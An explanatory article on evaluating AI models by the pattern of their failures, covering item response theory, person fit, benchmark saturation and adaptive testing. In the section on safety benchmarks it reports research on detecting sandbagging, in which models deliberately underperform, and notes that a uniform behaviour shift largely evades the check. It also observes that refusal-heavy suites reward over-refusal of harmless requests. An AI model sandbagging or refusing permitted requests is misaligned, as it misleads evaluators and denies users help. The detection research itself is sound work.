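# Measuring AI capability by where and how models fail

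## What an average score leaves out

Measuring AI capability by where and how models fail means studying the pattern of a model's errors as well as their number. More commonly, testers give a model a few hundred or a few thousand questions and publish the share it answers correctly as an average score. This score is easy to produce and compare, but two models with the same average can fail on different questions and in different ways, so people who rely on them will have quite different experiences. The methods for describing such differences come partly from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities with tests, and partly from engineering, where testers load a part until it breaks.

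### The parts of a test

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to written requests. An item is one question or task in a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring them, and a run is one pass of a model through that set. Headline accuracy is the share of all items the model gets right. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for what many researchers call a benchmark. This guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls mean accuracy useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on its own.

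Two runs of the same model rarely give identical results, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Some variation remains even when a tester turns that randomness off, because providers process requests in batches, which affects the output.

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Engineers at the AI developer Anthropic explain in their guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and budget that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance, and it can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published scientific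 results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive scaffold.

### Three models that score 60%

Suppose three models are tested on a benchmark of 100 items, 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. Model A solves every item on the three easiest levels and none on the two hardest. Model B solves 12 of the 20 items at each level, the same 12 on every run. Model C has a 60% chance of solving each item on each run, whatever its level. All three have an average accuracy of 60%, though C's score will vary from run to run.

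| Model | Solved at levels 1–3 (of 60) | Solved at levels 4–5 (of 40) | Solved on both of two runs (of 100) | Random item, five attempts: at least one success | Random item, five attempts: all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 36 | 24 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| C | about 36 | about 24 | about 36 | 99% | 8% |

Someone who relies on A can give it everything up to level three and do the rest themselves, provided they can judge how hard a request is. Judging difficulty doesn't help with B, which fails some of the easiest items and solves some of the hardest, so its user needs a list of the particular things it gets wrong. The list doesn't change, so the user can plan around it, but asking B again won't correct a wrong answer.

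C is the strangest of the three to work with because it has a 60% chance of getting any given item right. If its user can easily check each answer, for example by running tests on code, five attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). If C is an agent handling five refunds in a row with no one checking, the chance that it gets all five right is about 8% (0.6⁵).

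The example separates three questions that headline accuracy combines. The first is where on the difficulty scale a model fails. A has a clear failure point between levels three and four, while B and C have none. The second is what the failures are like. This is the only difference between B and C, which have the same expected success rate at every level. The third is how much stress it takes to make a model fail. The example cannot answer this because all three models took the test under one set of conditions.

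### Difficulty and the logistic curve

Real models rarely drop from perfect to hopeless between one level and the next. Success usually falls off gradually as items get harder, and the standard description of that fall is the logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs between 0 and 100%:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. A model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when a = 1 and 95% of the time when a = 3. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a third item parameter, a floor c, because a weak model can pick the right option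 for the wrong reasons. The chance of success then becomes c plus (1 − c) times the expression above. On an item with four options and a floor of 25%, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

One model's success rate can also be plotted against item difficulty. If the items share the same a, success falls as difficulty rises, and a sets how steeply. If the five levels are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, Model A roughly matches a curve with θ = 0.5 and a of about 10, which gives 99% at level three and under 1% at level four. A gentler curve with a = 1 and θ = 0.59 also averages 60%, but its success rates are 93, 83, 64, 40 and 20% from the easiest level to the hardest. A user of that second model would see it occasionally fail on easy work and occasionally succeed on hard work.

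B and C give a flat line at 60%, which the formula can match only if *a* is close to zero. A flat line may mean that a model's failures are unrelated to difficulty, or that the tester has measured difficulty badly. A model with a sharp limit on one difficulty scale can look like B on another. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, estimated item difficulty from 22 language models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

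### Stress, and the kind of failure

Testing under stress can reveal differences that the ordinary test misses. Suppose two models behave exactly like A on the ordinary test. The tester then adds twenty pages of irrelevant text before every item, without changing the items. One model still scores 60%, but the other now fails level three and drops to 40%.

Even a mild stress such as rewording questions can change many of a model's answers while its average score stays about the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions across four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. The average typically shifted by 5 points or less, and never by more than 7.3, but many individual answers changed, which the paper calls a "hidden instability".

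Some of that movement could be C's ordinary randomness. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked this by asking four models the same question repeatedly in one wording and then in several equivalent wordings. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Changing the wording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A good part of the instability therefore comes from the phrasing, and testers who only rerun the same prompt will not see it.

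The contrast between B and C also appears in real data, though less sharply. NIST found two tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent on any given question and varied more from question to question, which is closer to B. The pattern was reversed on the arguments, which is closer to C.

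Faghih and colleagues looked for the same contrast between models. They gave each model two scores: the chance that it succeeds on at least one of five wordings of a question, and the chance that it succeeds on all five. Among 118 pairs of models with averages within 2 points of each other, the two scores put the models in opposite orders 53% of the time. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, which had nearly the same average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when every wording had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one success was enough.

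Failures differ in severity as well as consistency. A wrong answer that comes with a warning does less damage than one stated with confidence, and a clumsy sentence in a draft matters less than a deleted database. Headline accuracy counts each of these as one failed item.

### How much of a score is chance

A score of 60% on 100 items is only a rough estimate of a model's true average. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n items. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,400 items.

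The formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points for all three models, but the uncertainty has different sources. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into the part due to the choice of questions and the part due to the model's inconsistency on each question. C's variance comes entirely from inconsistency, so ten runs of the same 100 items would cut the standard error to about 1.5 points. B's comes entirely from the choice of questions. It would get the same 60 items right in a hundred more runs, which wouldn't show how it would do on new ones. This is also true of A if the new items are drawn at random from the whole pool, but if the new test again has 20 items at each level, A will score exactly 60% again. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items and is known exactly for B, from generalized accuracy, which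 is performance on the wider universe of similar questions and remains uncertain for B.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, which they often are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Miller found that accounting for this clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

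Comparisons between models are even less certain, because both scores carry error. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing test results, warns that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise. Comparing results item by item can reduce this error. Suppose a rival to these models scores 70% on the same 100 items. If the tester compares only the two averages, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If the tester compares the two models on each item, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 4.7 points and the gap just passes the usual threshold for significance.

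Average scores are still useful. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) grants that picking the model with the best average is reasonable for many applications. It objects only to inferring that the top model is better across the board. A model with the best overall score on MMLU may still be weak at chemistry, which matters to someone building a chemistry tutor. Faghih and colleagues found that, across all their models, ranking by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking by the share of questions a model answered correctly in every wording. But among 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within 3 points, the more accurate model did worse on the second measure in 24% of cases. These results suggest that averages separate strong models from weak ones well enough but are a poor guide to choosing among near-equals, which by 2026 was often the choice at the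 top of a leaderboard.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In the example, a successor to A that mastered level four would score 80%, and one that mastered level five would score 100%. Any better model would also score 100%, however large the improvement.

Leading models came close to the highest achievable score on MMLU within about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and leading models then clustered between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores had little room to rise further.

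Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the standard error of that gap. The count deserves some caution because the index replaces the number of items with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A test of 10,000 items therefore gets the error bars of a test of 100. With the true number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The index also does not distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at the same low level, which the paper calls stagnation. Mastery would be good news, and saturation is a problem only when it hides differences that still exist.

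When a harder benchmark replaces one that is no longer useful, it stays useful for less time than it used to. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it was giving up a popular test of software repair, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the newer test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that an audit found about 30% of the tasks broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

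Tests built around difficulty can also become imprecise once models start solving their hardest tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2026 METR's hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, and METR could place its time horizon only between 5 and 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evidence on public models. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on work that a computer can check, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff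 judged none of the designs useful.

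## Item response theory: reading ability from the pattern of wrong answers

Models A and B both score 60%, but A solves every item up to a certain difficulty, while B fails some items at every level. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from one table of right and wrong answers. Some versions rate A and B equally able, some rate A higher, and some rate B higher. Person fit, a related statistic that measures how unusual a pattern of answers is, easily distinguishes the two.

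### From school tests to language models

A raw score depends on the test as well as the pupil, who may get 90% on an easy paper and 40% on a hard one. In 1952 Frederic Lord published a theory that treated ability as separate from the score and described how the chance of answering each item correctly rises with ability. Georg Rasch published a simpler version in 1960. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, credit Rasch less with the formula, which others had written down before, than with the requirement that a comparison between two people come out the same whichever items they answer. In chapters for a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick, Allan Birnbaum worked out how to allow for guessing and for differences in discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

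Researchers began applying item response theory to machines in the 2010s. In 2016 Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues applied it to classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, by treating each classifier as a test-taker and each example as an item. A year later Hernández-Orallo argued that AI evaluation in general should measure abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu compared item parameters learned from people's answers with parameters learned from "artificial crowds" of neural networks.

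The tables have since become very large. Truong and Koyejo use one with 4,416 language models and 21,176 questions, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. This kind of analysis needs each model's answers to individual items, so it can't be done with published averages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs such data.

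### One, two, three or four parameters

Every version of the theory gives each item a logistic curve that rises with ability. The fullest version in common use adds a ceiling, d, to the difficulty b, the discrimination a and the floor c:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The ability θ describes the model, and the other four numbers describe the item. The ceiling, which Barton and Lord introduced in 1981, is a very strong model's success rate on the item. A ceiling of 0.95 means even the strongest model misses the item 5% of the time, perhaps because it slips or because the grader rejects a correct answer.

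Setting d to 1 gives the three-parameter model. Setting c to 0 as well gives the two-parameter model, and also fixing every item's discrimination at the same value, usually 1, gives the one-parameter, or Rasch, model.

In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, both measured in logits. One extra logit of ability multiplies an AI model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7, on every item. The ratio of two models' odds is therefore the same on every item, as Rasch required. This no longer holds when items differ in discrimination. If one model is a logit stronger than another, its odds are 1.6 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 and 7.4 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 2.

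Truong and Koyejo describe a long dispute over this property. Rasch's followers consider it part of the definition of measurement and would discard items that do not fit the model. Their opponents argue that a statistical model should describe the data, and that discarding items loses information. For AI tests, the choice determines whether headline accuracy summarizes ability completely or leaves some information out.

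### Estimating abilities and items together

The tester starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 for each right answer or a 0 for each wrong one. The tester knows neither the models' abilities nor the items' parameters, but either would be easy to estimate if the other were known. The tester could estimate an item's parameters by fitting a curve of success against ability, and a model's ability by finding the value that makes its answers most probable.

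One solution, used by Takayama and Shimizu (2026) in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, is to alternate between two steps. Starting from rough guesses, they update every ability while holding the items fixed, then update every item's difficulty and discrimination while holding the abilities fixed. They repeat both steps until the estimates settle, though these aren't guaranteed to be the best overall solution.

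The tester also has to fix the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted success rates, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) prevents the first kind of shift by setting the average difficulty to 0. Other studies give the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) calls the choice of scale for such hidden quantities arbitrary. An ability of 1.2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models and items defined the scale.

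Four other estimation methods are common in AI research:

- Marginal maximum likelihood treats the abilities as draws from a bell curve. It averages over that curve to estimate the items, and estimates each model's ability afterwards. According to *py-irt* (2022), it copes badly with large datasets.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, which also shows how uncertain they are. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) warns that its computing cost can be very high and grows with the data.
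- Variational inference replaces the exact calculation with a simpler approximation that runs much faster.
- A pseudo-Siamese network, the method of *Lost in Benchmarks?*, uses a neural network to estimate abilities and item parameters together. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that it gives single best estimates without a margin of error, and adds one.

### When equal scores mean equal ability

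Suppose the tester knows the item parameters and wants to compare two models with the same score. Each model solved one of two items, an easy one at −2 and a hard one at 2. Under the Rasch model, the chance of solving only the hard item divided by the chance of solving only the easy one is e^(−4), or about 1/55. Solving only the hard item is therefore surprising, but the ratio does not depend on ability, so the tester cannot use this result to tell whether the model is weak or strong.

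The same cancellation happens on a test of any length. If a model's answers are independent of one another, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of the separate probabilities. In the two-parameter model, that product is highest at the ability where

Σ aⱼxⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model solved item j and 0 if it failed, and Pⱼ(θ) is the chance of success at ability θ. The left side adds up the discriminations of the items the model solved. The right side is the expected total for a model of ability θ. Difficulty affects only the right side, which is the same function of θ for every model that took the test.

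In the Rasch model every a is 1, so the left side is the number of right answers. This raw score is a sufficient statistic, which means that also knowing which items an AI model solved adds nothing to the estimate of its ability. A and B both solved 60 items, so both get an ability of 0.59.

Two models that solve the same number of items can get different ability estimates when the items differ in discrimination. On a test of four items with difficulty 0 and discriminations of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2, a model that solves only the first two has a weighted score of 1 out of 5 and an ability of about −0.86, while a model that solves only the last two has a weighted score of 4 and an ability of about +0.86. The Rasch model would give both an ability of 0 because each solved two of the four items.

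Applied to A and B, five assumptions about the same 100 items give these abilities:

| Assumption about the items | A's ability | B's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Every discrimination is 1 (Rasch) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination 0.5 at levels 1–3, 2 at levels 4–5 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| Discrimination 2 at levels 1–3, 0.5 at levels 4–5 | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| Every discrimination is 1, floor of 25% | 0.30 | −0.90 |
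| Every discrimination is 1, ceiling of 95% | 0.65 | 1.09 |

Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row. A ranks higher when the easy items discriminate best, and B ranks higher when the hard items do, because B solved 24 of the hard items and A solved none.

A floor favours A for another reason. It multiplies each item's weight by the chance that a right answer came from knowledge rather than luck, and this chance depends on the model's ability. With a floor of 25%, a right answer on an item three logits below the model's ability keeps 99% of its weight, while one on an item three logits above keeps only 17%, so B's successes on the hardest items add little to its estimate. A ceiling favours B instead, because it treats some failures on easy items as slips and so reduces the effect of the failures that lower B's estimate most.

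A model that solves every item has no finite ability estimate under any of these assumptions, because its answers keep getting more probable as θ rises. Software usually avoids this by assuming that extreme abilities are rare, so the estimate for a model that has saturated a test depends heavily on that assumption.

### Do harder items prove more ability?

Researchers often explain item response theory as giving more credit for solving harder items, which is true when models take different tests, because 60% on a hard test requires more ability than 60% on an easy one. When two models get equal scores on the same test, though, the one that solved more hard items must also have failed more easy ones. In the Rasch model, these differences cancel exactly, so both models get the same ability estimate.

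Li and colleagues compare two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The model that did better on the harder items received an ability estimate of 1.2, and the one that did better on the easier items received 0.6. Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the harder items discriminating better, which is correct. They also make the common claim that success on a hard item is stronger evidence of ability than success on an easy one. This is wrong for the three-parameter model they used, which gives less weight to successes on hard items. The difference in discrimination must therefore have been large enough to outweigh that discount.

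Their ability estimates seem to capture something that accuracy misses. When they split WinoGrande's items in half at random and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.943 by accuracy and 0.981 by ability. The difference was larger between related tests. Rankings on college and high-school chemistry correlated at 0.439 by accuracy and 0.904 by ability. This supports weighting items by how well they discriminate, but it gives no general reason to reward success on hard items. If a benchmark's hardest items are hard because they are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, their discrimination will be low, and solving them should earn little credit.

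Accuracy and ability agree for most purposes. Their correlation was 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.96 on HellaSwag, which tests everyday inference. When Li and colleagues ranked models by ability instead of accuracy, between 23% and 31% moved by more than ten places, but ten places is a small move in a list of more than 3,000.

### Person fit

The Rasch model gives A and B the same ability but assigns different probabilities to their answer patterns. Person fit measures how well a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers matches what its estimated ability predicts. A common person-fit statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the probability of the observed pattern, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. An ordinary pattern scores near zero. An AI model that fails easy items and solves hard ones gets a negative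 score.

For a model with an ability of 0.59, the expected log-probability of the answer pattern on the example's 100 items is about −50.5, with a standard deviation of about 5. B's pattern has a log-probability of −88.5, which gives an l_z of −7.7, and A's has −28.5, which gives +4.4. A's answers follow item difficulty more closely than the Rasch model predicts, since a model of that ability should miss a few easy items and solve a few hard ones.

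Person fit cannot distinguish B from C, whose l_z would also be about −7.7 on a typical run, so telling them apart requires repeated runs. The statistic also doesn't identify the cause of an odd pattern. When the test-taker is human, testers usually suspect cheating or carelessness. A language model may have memorised some hard items from its training data, or it may lack one skill that several easy items need. The answer key may also be wrong.

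### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest application of these methods to AI safety tests, covering 192 language models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, how it handles health questions where harm depends on context, and whether it answers truthfully. An answer counts as correct if the benchmark rewards it, so "ability" here means a tendency to behave in the rewarded way.

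The team first compared versions of the theory and chose the two-parameter model. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a standard statistical test rejected the Rasch model on all eight. The Rasch model still did better on seven under a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, which the team attributed to the penalty. Under a milder criterion, adding a floor helped on one benchmark, and adding a ceiling as well helped on none.

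They fitted it to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller number of underlying factors. One factor explained 47% of the variation between the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their criteria favoured two factors over three, so they consider only the finding that there are at least two to be robust.

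Refusal strictness shows why an average safety score can mislead. Models with high ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Averaging the three benchmarks therefore partly cancels out differences in strictness. Because the suite has five benchmarks that reward refusal and only one devoted to over-refusal, a model can also raise its overall average by refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless.

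Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether person fit can reveal a model that deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. They used 196 HarmBench items and set the threshold so that the check flagged 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 28 of 31 runs (90%) when the altered behaviour was confined to one category of harm, and 29 of 30 (97%) when it was confined to certain marked items. It flagged only 11 of 31 (35%) when the models changed their behaviour on every item, because a model that shifts all its answers in one direction looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of the runs in this last group. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

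These rates are high, but the experiment was small and differs from the case that worries safety researchers most. The altered models appeared safer than they normally were, whereas a model hiding a dangerous skill would appear weaker. None of them had been trained to evade the check. If 2 of 100 models were selectively underperforming, the check would probably flag both, along with about ten that were not, so a flag is only a reason to examine a model more closely.

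The same data show that even several ability estimates leave out many differences between models. Among 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item test could not separate 41 pairs on any of the eight benchmarks. Those 41 pairs still differed in score on a median of 1,052 items and a minimum of 284. Some of these differences are noise. When models were asked the same questions twice, their scores changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark, and on 25% on another where small changes in wording could flip the score.

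### One ability or several

The basic IRT models assume that all the answers depend on a single ability. If a benchmark mixes algebra with chemistry, a model that is strong in one and weak in the other gets a middling ability estimate that describes neither. B might be such a model. If its seemingly scattered failures were all in chemistry, they would have a clear pattern, and its poor person fit would be due to a badly chosen scale.

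Even a benchmark with a single purpose can measure more than one ability. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, built BenchMIRT, a tool that estimates which abilities each question draws on. WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark, contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that check for excessive refusal. BenchMIRT linked the harmful prompts mainly to safety and the harmless ones mainly to general reasoning.

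Multidimensional item response theory replaces the single ability with several, and gives each item a separate weight for each ability. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used 35 mathematical abilities, such as geometry and multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled the abilities each item requires, and experts checked a sample of the labels. The team then estimated a profile for each of 41 models and used it to predict answers to unseen items. When they compared a randomly chosen solved item with a randomly chosen failed one, the solved item had the higher predicted success rate 80% to 89% of the time within a benchmark and 77% to 86% of the time on a different benchmark. Guessing would give 50%.

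The predictions are better evidence for the method than its other main check, which compared each estimated ability with accuracy on the items linked to it. The estimates were based partly on those same items, so some agreement was inevitable. Even so, the agreement was weak for abilities with fewer than ten items. But good predictions do not show that all 35 abilities are necessary, since a single ability combined with item difficulty can predict a good deal.

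Every added ability means more parameters to estimate from the same table. Li and colleagues found that tinyBenchmarks, an earlier project that estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models, fitted the data badly on all five benchmarks they checked. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted several abilities directly to their items, predictions for unseen models improved greatly with a second ability, about half as much again with a third, and only slightly with a fourth. The larger fits estimated up to 25,000 parameters from only 134 models.

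### Independent answers

The theory also assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one item doesn't predict success on another. Questions that share a passage, as in DROP, violate this assumption, as do near-duplicates. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such dependence among items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using data on more than 4,000 models. Dependence makes ability estimates, like average scores, look too precise, and it can also distort the weights. If results on several items are correlated because the items share a passage, the fitting procedure can overestimate their discrimination, and the weighted score then counts the same skill several times.

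Repeated runs raise a similar problem. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* counts how often a model solves each item over several runs, and treats the runs as independent draws with the same chance of success. This assumption suits C but not B, whose answers never change. Ten runs of B contain no more information than one, so a formula that counts them as ten will greatly understate the uncertainty in B's results.

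The models may not be independent test-takers either, because many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few base models. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related models can violate the assumptions behind their margins of error. Truong and Koyejo add that the "population" of AI models is arbitrary, because it consists of whichever models researchers chose to test.

### Many items and few models

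Human tests typically have tens or hundreds of items and thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks often have more items than test-takers. The shortage of test-takers is worse for agents, because each test-taker is a combination of model and scaffold, and the estimated ability belongs partly to the scaffold. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 items and results for 134 such combinations, according to Stanford University's online chapter on the subject.

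Difficulty and discrimination are hard to estimate from so few test-takers. If an item divides the tested models perfectly into strong and weak, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that the estimates can be fragile. They split their models into two halves and fitted each separately. On AdvBench, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other, and on HarmBench they kept 38%. Assuming that extreme values are rare raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

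In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated tables of answers under three versions of the theory, using item parameters and spreads of ability from six widely used benchmarks. They then checked how well four methods (marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and the pseudo-Siamese network) recovered the true values across 18,000 conditions. The older methods could be too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle large benchmarks, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Such departures from a bell curve are common in real sets of models, for example when a few leading models are far more capable than many small ones.

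Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, had the same difficulty with real data. On results from 2,211 models, a standard program for marginal maximum likelihood failed to reach a solution for the four largest of six benchmarks, all with more than 1,000 items. A popular variational program was much less accurate than the alternatives on simulated data, so the team left it out of the comparison. Their own method, which alternates between estimating abilities and estimating items, was 41 to 86 times faster than the next fastest. A faster program is still limited to the models that exist, so it solves only half of the problem that Jiang and colleagues describe.

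Running the same models again does not help much because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated queries reduce the noise in each model's answers but do not add new test-takers. They propose getting more information from each answer instead. For some models, researchers can see the probability assigned to each option on a multiple-choice item. A model that gives the right option a probability of 95% and one that gives it 40% may both answer correctly, and an ordinary table records a 1 for each. Takayama and Shimizu use the probabilities in place of these scores and fit the usual two-parameter curve. When a model's probabilities are not available, they use its right and wrong answers in the same calculation.

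In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with only right-or-wrong answers. This is partly a result of the design, because they generated the probabilities with less noise. Adding right-or-wrong answers to a precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse when the calculation weighted every observation equally.

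The method also requires answer probabilities and right-or-wrong answers to measure the same thing. A model's probability for option B straight after reading the question may differ from how often it chooses B after reasoning at length, and for models that reason first, the immediate probability may not be available. When Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from HELM, another large collection of test results, they found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. Using more data per model can therefore make a difference between procedures look like a difference in ability.

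## Building tests around the difficulty of their questions

Once a tester has estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can work out which items are most worth asking. A model that has solved a hard competition problem will almost certainly get 7 + 5 right, so the tester would spend money on that question and learn almost nothing. Item response theory has a formula for how much information an answer gives about a model's ability. Researchers use it to cut benchmarks to a small fraction of their length and to find weaknesses in old ones. Both uses depend on difficulty values that can be wrong in several ways.

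### How much one answer tells

In the two-parameter model, the information that an item provides about a model of ability θ is

I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

where a is the item's discrimination and P(θ) is the model's chance of solving it. The product P(1 − P) is largest when the chance is 50%, so an item tells the tester most when its difficulty equals the model's ability. With a discrimination of 1.5, a matched item provides 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. If the same item is three units too easy, the model solves it 98.9% of the time and the information drops to 0.024. The matched item therefore tells the tester about 23 times as much. An item three units too hard is just as useless, because the failure is equally predictable.

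Information adds up across independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of 11.1. That takes 20 items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, or 455 items that are three units easier than that.

| Discrimination | Matched item | One unit too easy | Three units too easy |
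|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.037 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.001 |

High discrimination helps only when the model's ability is close to the item's difficulty. When the two are three units apart, an item with a discrimination of 3 provides less information than one with a discrimination of 0.5. Guessing also reduces the information an item provides. A four-option question whose difficulty equals the model's ability provides 40% less than it would without the 25% floor from guessing.

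Matching items' difficulty to a model's ability doesn't shorten a test much by itself. With every discrimination set to 1, the 100 items in the earlier example provide a total information of 16.7 about a model with an ability of 0.59. Sixty-seven perfectly matched items would provide the same information. A larger reduction requires items with higher discrimination, or an original benchmark where most items are far from the model's level.

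### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test picks each item in the light of the answers so far. Education researchers developed the method for exams taken on a computer, and Li and colleagues apply it to language models in four steps:

1. Set the ability estimate to 0, the middle of the scale, and give the model the item whose difficulty is closest to that.
2. Update the estimate, using all the answers so far and an assumption about how abilities are spread. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the first item has a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing floor, a right answer moves the estimate to about 0.53 and a wrong one to −0.53.
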